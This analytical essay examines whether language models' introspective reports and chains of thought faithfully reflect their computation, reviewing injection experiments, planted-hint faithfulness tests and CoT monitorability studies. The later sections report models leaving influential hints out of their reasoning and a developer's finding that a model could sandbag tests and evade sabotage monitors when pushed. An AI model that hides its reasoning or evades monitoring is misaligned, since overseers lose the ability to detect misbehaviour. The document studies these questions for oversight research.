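### Treating reports as data

Dennett proposed a method, heterophenomenology, for using people's reports without having to trust them as explanations. As Epstein (2025) describes it in *Daniel Dennett*, researchers collect people's reports of their experience, accept them as evidence of how things seem to those people, and then look for an objective account of why their brains produce such reports. In the stockings experiment, they would record that the right-hand pair seemed better to a shopper, but they would not accept her explanation of why until they had tested it.

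Epstein does not apply the method to language models' accounts of themselves. He reports only that Dennett thought language models were very good at leading people to attribute beliefs and motives to them without justification. Applying the method to a model's reports is therefore an inference, but Dennett considered a similar case in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He imagined someone asking Shakey, a real robot, how it told boxes from pyramids. Depending on its design, Shakey might describe searching through long strings of digits, or drawing lines round edges in its mind's eye, or it might say that some things just look boxy. An observer would have to examine the robot to find out what each answer corresponded to.

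With a language model, the method would let researchers record an account, check whether it changes when they reword the question, and try to explain why the model produces it. They could also use the account as a hypothesis, for example by searching for a carry if Claude's reply suggested one. The method would not let them cite the reply as evidence that the carry exists. It also would not let them ignore all of a model's reports because one was false, since they can study what causes a false report too.

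Dennett treated people as the authority on how things seem to them, but not on why things seem that way. This part of his method is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has established that anything seems any way to one. Researchers can safely record only that the model produces certain text under certain conditions.

### Detecting an inserted concept

A model's report is easier to check if the experimenter has created the state it is supposed to describe. Lindsey recorded the internal activity of several Claude models after the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference is a direction in the model's internal states that represents that word. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its processing, added the direction to its internal activity on some trials, and asked whether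 it had detected anything.

A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the injection at the most effective layer and strength. The versions Anthropic released to the public gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, far below the 20 per cent success rate.

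The model had to report the injected thought before its own words revealed it, because it could otherwise have inferred the thought from them. In one trial, it denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. In another, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had affected its words but not its report. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no".

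Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model said that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the direction for bread into the model's earlier states, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier states, so Lindsey could make it claim a word it had not chosen by changing them.

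Later studies distinguish between detecting an injected concept and naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that the model detected 242 of them on at least 32 per cent of trials. A regression on the injected directions alone accounted for 44.4 per cent of the variation in detection, so some concepts are easier to detect partly because of how the model represents them.

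*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports similar tests on two other models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Both detected a substantial share of injections but often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a frequent guess. Lindsey had found that "apple" was also one of the most common false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. A model may therefore detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people guessed the causes of their choices. Some of the apparent detection may not be genuine, since the study attributes some of the "yes" answers to a bias created by the particular question asked.

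All these tests used an artificial disturbance, and in the main ones the model was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Describing addition correctly would be harder, because the model would have to report several ordinary states and how they combined.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

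A study from July 2026 offers a possible reason why a model can report some of its states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to express in words, whether or not it does so. They used a method called the Jacobian lens. If *h* is the model's state at some layer and position in the text, a small change to *h* will change the model's final state at that position and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives describes the effect. They averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

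J = average of ∂(final state)/∂*h*.

Multiplying a state by J, then applying the model's normal procedure for turning its final state into word probabilities, gives a ranked list of words. The state tends to make the model produce these words, now or later, across many contexts. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. "J-space" is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of states that can be built from a few of these word directions.

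Dehaene and colleagues report that the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity, yet often contains the intermediate results of deliberate reasoning. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither number. The J-space did not contain routine information, such as the number of characters in the current line, unless the task required it. Anthropic says that a model prevented from using its J-space could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more advanced abilities.

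In one intervention, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it was reading a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the country's old currency as the franc, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. As with the split-brain patients, the experimenters knew why the report was wrong because they had caused the error.

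These results come mainly from Anthropic's study of its own models, though Neel Nanda independently replicated some of them on a model with public parameters. The basic form of the lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

The findings suggest that the estimate and the last-digit look-up may be routine processing outside the J-space, which would have left Claude 3.5 Haiku with nothing to draw on except explanations it had learned from text. Dehaene and Naccache suspect a dissociation of this kind but say that the evidence is not yet sufficient. The hidden 9 and 7 show that at least some arithmetic does enter the J-space, so this explanation is uncertain. Researchers could test it by applying the lens while a model adds 36 and 59, to see whether the estimate of 92, a carried 1 or neither appears. If "carry" appeared only after someone asked for an explanation, and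 suppressing it changed the explanation but not the sum, they would have good evidence that the model composed its account afterwards.

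## Reasoning written before the answer: tests with planted hints

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 only after it had added 36 and 59, so its description could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so a model that has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" can read the carried 1 from its own text when it adds the tens. The text is then part of the mechanism, much as figures on paper are part of how a person does a long sum.

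A model's chain of thought may not be the whole mechanism that produces its answer. The answer can also depend directly on the question, and the network does a lot of computation to choose each word that it never writes down. Even if the answer depends entirely on the chain of thought, the text may not show why the model wrote those steps rather than others. Researchers look for such omissions by adding something to the question that can change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

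### One test from start to finish

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023). They put misleading patterns into prompts, such as a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards those the pattern suggested, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

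Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version of the test on 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, from school and university subjects up to graduate-level science. For a chemistry question about which of four salts dissolves best in water, the test would go like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint. Suppose the model answers B.
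2. Pick a wrong option at random, say C, and ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor of chemistry believes the answer is C.
3. Check whether the answer has changed to C. If it is still B, or has become D, leave this run out of the count.
4. If the answer is now C, give the chain of thought to a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

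A run counts as faithful if the reasoning says that the professor's opinion was the deciding factor, and as unfaithful if it says only that C has the weakest bonds and so dissolves best. The final score is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young calls this a faithfulness rate, but it is a disclosure rate, because the judge doesn't check whether the rest of the reasoning is true.

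Five of Young's six hints added text to the question. They changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of those, a disclosure rate of 69.7 per cent.

Some of these answers might have changed even without the hint. Young asked each question only once without it, so a model whose answer varied between B and C from one run to the next could count as influenced when the professor's hint had made no difference. In that case, reasoning that didn't mention the professor would be accurate. Asking each question several times without the hint would show how often this happens.

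The test also ignores runs where the answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, and that many didn't mention the hint then either. Leaving out the hint is harder to criticise in these cases, since a hint with no effect on the answer is not part of the reason for it.

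### What the disclosure rate depends on

Young took his six types of hint from Yanda Chen and colleagues' "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). He reports that they found average disclosure rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A model whose training led it to exploit hints more often disclosed doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

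Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure. His hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and he thinks his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. So a model's disclosure rate varies between versions of the test.

The judge's effect is clear from the rates for different hints. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as one judge and a two-stage method as another. The two-stage method accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

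| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
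| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the Claude Sonnet 4 column that models are least open about social pressure. But by the two-stage method, models disclose the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. This is probably because Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, not just whether the reasoning mentioned it. A model might write that the professor favours C, say that it will check for itself, and then find a chemical argument for C. This mentions the professor's opinion but implies that it didn't affect the answer. If it did, the reasoning is more misleading than if it had left the professor out.

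The models' rates differed widely under both methods. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models with this judge, at 68.3 per cent, and first under the two-stage method, at 98.9 per cent.

Young also did a rougher count of key words, which found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap alone does not establish that, because a short reply normally leaves out most of the working. Still, someone who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

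### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Hint tests change the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the chain of thought instead, to find out whether the answer depended on it. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains of thought averaged four sentences. They cut each one off before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for its answer at each point.

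The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those people own at least four, and the model must work out what percentage of the population own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly chose D, 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent in its reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose C, 4.67 per cent, although D was slightly closer. The answer therefore depended on the written steps.

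For four of the eight sets, the table shows the model's accuracy and roughly how often its answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
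| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could already answer without it. In the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy only slightly.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways the text might help other than through its meaning. Longer text gives a network more computation before it answers, but replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy. The exact wording might contain information that people can't read, but accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning. The benefit for that model therefore seems to have come from the meaning of the sentences.

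Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. In seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On problems of addition, reasoning also changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. This is consistent with the case of 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer in one word.

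Reasoning could still be true even if deleting it leaves the answer the same. Suppose the carrying program prints its working before its answer but never reads the printout. Deleting the printout doesn't change the sum, although everything in it is accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept this point and say they had no independent way to learn how the model really reasoned.

Another weakness of their test with mistakes is that the model went on writing after the mistake, so it could sometimes correct it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter method, which corrupts one step and deletes all the later ones so that the model can't correct the mistake in writing. But reasoning that stops abruptly is unusual text, and the interruption itself may change some answers. The paper combines this method with measurements of the network's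 internal states, in problems about matching brackets, logic and arithmetic.

### An incomplete report or a false one?

Fazl Barez and colleagues argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) that chains of thought often misrepresent how models reach their conclusions, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that much of the evidence comes from hint tests, in which every omission counts as a falsehood. A network's computation is spread over many parts, and any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

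Zaman and Srivastava began by repeating the hint test on three small models. Their hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in attached data, and a visual hint, in which black squares marked the correct options in some worked examples and the hinted option in the new question. The models did not mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it changed their answer. The researchers then examined those cases in other ways.

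When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. Using a method by Martin Tutek and colleagues, they also retrained models to forget one reasoning step, then asked for the answer without any written reasoning. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. So chains of thought that omitted the hint often contained steps that affected the answer.

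Their next experiment asked whether the model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and kept the *n* that led to the hinted answer. If *c* of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one that does is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With the professor's hint, this score was close to 0.9 for the model Gemma 3 4B when *k* was 16. For the other two small models it rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. With the other hints it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava took the rise as a sign that the reports were incomplete, since a model whose reasoning was truly unfaithful should not start mentioning the hint if given more attempts.

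That inference is weak, because the score rises with *k* whenever any of the reports mention the hint. If 4 out of 40 do, the score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.88 for 16, even though nine reports in ten still omit the hint. If almost none do, the score stays near zero. The different curves for different hints may therefore show only that models mention the professor more often than black squares. The judge was also unreliable. Of the chains of thought it marked as mentioning the hint, only 36 per cent did so when the researchers read them, and it missed most of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held, but they did not check the scores for repeated attempts in this way.

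Their best evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the chain of thought the model had written without it. To measure the effect through the reasoning, they removed the hint from the question and inserted the chain of thought the model had written with it. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20, and the effect through the reasoning is 0.35.

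With the professor's hint, the effect through the reasoning was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was usually stronger when the attached data gave the answer, while the effect through the reasoning was usually stronger with the black squares. Results for larger models were more mixed. For example, Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the attached data.

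A hint in Turpin's experiment could affect the answer entirely by changing which arguments the model writes down. The experiment is therefore compatible with a simple causal chain, in which the question affects the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. A forum essay, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, takes the experiment to rule out that chain, but the direct effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured are better evidence against it.

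The experiment also shows why written reasoning can mislead a reader even when it helps cause the answer. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write that C has the weakest bonds, and the model then chooses C because of that sentence, the sentence is a cause of the answer. But the reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out what prompted the sentence. It would be false if the model also wrote that the professor had no influence, or gave a calculation that the answer did not depend on. Measuring the two routes shows whether the text affects the answer, but someone still has to compare each claim in the text with the computation.

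### When the model needs the written steps

A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether models would leave a hint out of their written reasoning less often if the hint itself took work to understand. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them.

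The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer outright, while another defined it as the length of a piece of Latin text plus 4,002. They measured the probability the model gave to the clue's answer when it had to reply at once. If this was at most 1 per cent, they said the clue required a chain of thought.

The researchers judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, and the model says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This meets the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, but fails the strict one because it credits a dream instead of the clue. If the model says only that the number 23 came from divine inspiration, it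 fails both, since it neither acknowledges the clue nor shows the calculation.

Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three that might have failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were not reliable even on complex clues. So when a model needs to write out its steps, readers can nearly always see them but may not learn where they came from.

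METR also had OpenAI's model o3 judge whether each run had used a clue, without seeing the prompt. It recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used one and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the rest. The models often did not mention the easiest clues, but o3 did almost as well on these, presumably because the reasoning did not look like a real solution to the problem. These are excellent results for an experiment, but in practice false alarms could outnumber correct detections. If 10 of 10,000 runs used a clue, a detector with these rates would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 380 runs that had not used one.

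To get enough data, METR had to use an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues. Arav Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 newer models without that pressure, following a study of Google's Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues. When given simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 points, the figure for GPT-5.5. With hints that the models had to decode, the difference was never more than 5 points. This was partly because the models used the complex hints less often, and Dhoot points out that the experiment can't show whether they were unable to decode these hints or less inclined to use them.

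Dhoot therefore measured how much each model needed its reasoning to decode a hint, by subtracting its accuracy when answering immediately from its accuracy with a chain of thought. Most models needed written steps for a hint such as "(381 × 350) mod 4", but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Making the numbers longer had little effect, perhaps because the problem has a shortcut: 381 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 350 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2. A task that seems to require written reasoning may have an easier solution that the researchers overlooked.

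Models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and type of hint, less than 30 per cent of uses went unacknowledged. Dhoot warns that training could remove this habit, because the task doesn't require the model to write the steps.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish their own assessments. Anthropic says in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it does next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that this model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from the signals it gives, including its chain of thought.

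According to the overview, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught and sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

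However, the decrease also appears in more technical results. The Stack's trade news report *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of the tests, which compare monitors that see only the inputs and chain of thought with others that see the model's actions or all of these. The tests measure recall, the proportion of misbehaving runs that a monitor catches.

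Anthropic's statement is about how well the reasoning matches later behaviour, and OpenAI's is about how much a monitor can detect. Neither directly shows whether the reasoning is faithful. A chain of thought could omit most of the computation and still reveal every attempt at sabotage. Šekrst summarises reasons to expect training to change monitorability. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, and penalising suspicious reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions.

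### Scoring an explanation by what a reader can predict

Simulatability measures how well a reader of an explanation can predict what a system will do on other inputs. One way to score it is

gain = (proportion predicted correctly with the explanation) − (proportion predicted correctly without it).

The test inputs should differ from the one the explanation came with, because a chain of thought usually states its own answer, which a reader could repeat with no understanding. Subtracting the score the reader gets without the explanation removes credit for anything the reader could already predict.

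Suppose the table program's stored answer is ten too low whenever the units add up to 10 or more. The program prints this explanation: "I add the units and the tens separately, but I never carry." Without the explanation, a reader expects normal arithmetic and correctly predicts 5,500 of the 10,000 possible answers. With it, the reader predicts all 10,000. This gain, from 55% to 100%, is 45 percentage points, the most any explanation could add.

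Yet the explanation is false, because the program looks up stored answers and never adds. Testing more sums from 0 to 99 would not reveal this, because the score is already perfect. Erasing one cell would reveal it, because a program that added the units and tens separately would have no such cell to lose. An explanation can therefore be as useful as possible for prediction and still describe a procedure that is only weakly equivalent to the one the program uses.

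A false explanation can also pass a test because of which changed inputs were chosen. Suppose a medical model's explanation is that it recommends a vaccine to everyone over 65, but it actually recommends the vaccine whenever a record contains the word "retired". If age and retirement agree in 90 of 100 patient records, a reader who believes the explanation will predict the model's output correctly for those 90. If the reader would have got 50 right without the explanation, it raises their accuracy by 40 percentage points. But the same explanation would give the wrong prediction every time in a test using only retired people under 65 and working people over 65.

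Planted hints can be used in the same way. A reader who sees only the argument about weak bonds will expect the model to keep choosing C even if the professor changes his mind to D. If the model then chooses D, the reader's prediction is wrong because the explanation left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava note that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint can also let a reader reproduce the model's answer. Whether the omission leads to wrong predictions depends on whether the new inputs change the hint.

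### Applying Dennett's and Chomsky's standards

Dennett's and Chomsky's arguments suggest different standards for a chain of thought. The arguments are about beliefs and grammars, so both standards extend them to the written reasoning of language models.

By a standard drawn from Dennett, a report succeeds if people who believe it can predict the model's behaviour across the changes that matter to them. The report that omits the professor fails if those changes include expert opinions. Claude's account of carrying predicts the right totals as long as the model adds correctly, but it improves little on what readers would have predicted without it. The false explanation from the faulty table program does very well, since it replaces a list of 4,500 errors with one sentence.

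A standard drawn from Chomsky requires a report to state the principles that generate the answer, but not every detail, just as a grammar leaves out how a speaker builds a sentence. Zaman and Srivastava's defence of incomplete reports therefore has some merit under this standard too. A report can leave out routine arithmetic, but it must mention the professor's opinion if that opinion determined which argument the model wrote. The dream report states the correct calculation but gives the wrong reason for doing it. The faulty table's explanation fails the standard completely, no matter how well it predicts.

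Dennett's standard is enough for a monitor meant to raise an alarm when a model misbehaves. The reasoning only has to look different in those cases, and METR's detector often worked even when the model didn't acknowledge the clue. The standard is also enough for a bank that wants to know whether a model's stated reasons for refusing loans reliably predict its decisions. The bank could change only the applicant's nationality and check whether the decision changed in a way the stated reasons wouldn't predict. Such tests can miss rare failures, and they support predictions only for the kinds of change that people have tried.

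If the bank found that nationality mattered, its engineers would need to meet Chomsky's standard to repair the model properly. As with the loan summaries that Smith and colleagues discuss, the bias might come from a plan or from a habit, and removing one would leave the other in place. A scientist who claims to know how a model reasons must also meet this standard, and so must a developer who bases a safety guarantee for untested situations on the model's stated principles. None of them can rely on the chain of thought without testing it through interventions inside the network.

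People who need only Dennett's standard still have to test each new model. One model may be able to do multiplication without writing out the steps that another needs, and OpenAI's results for Astra show that a monitor that works on one model may not work on its successor.
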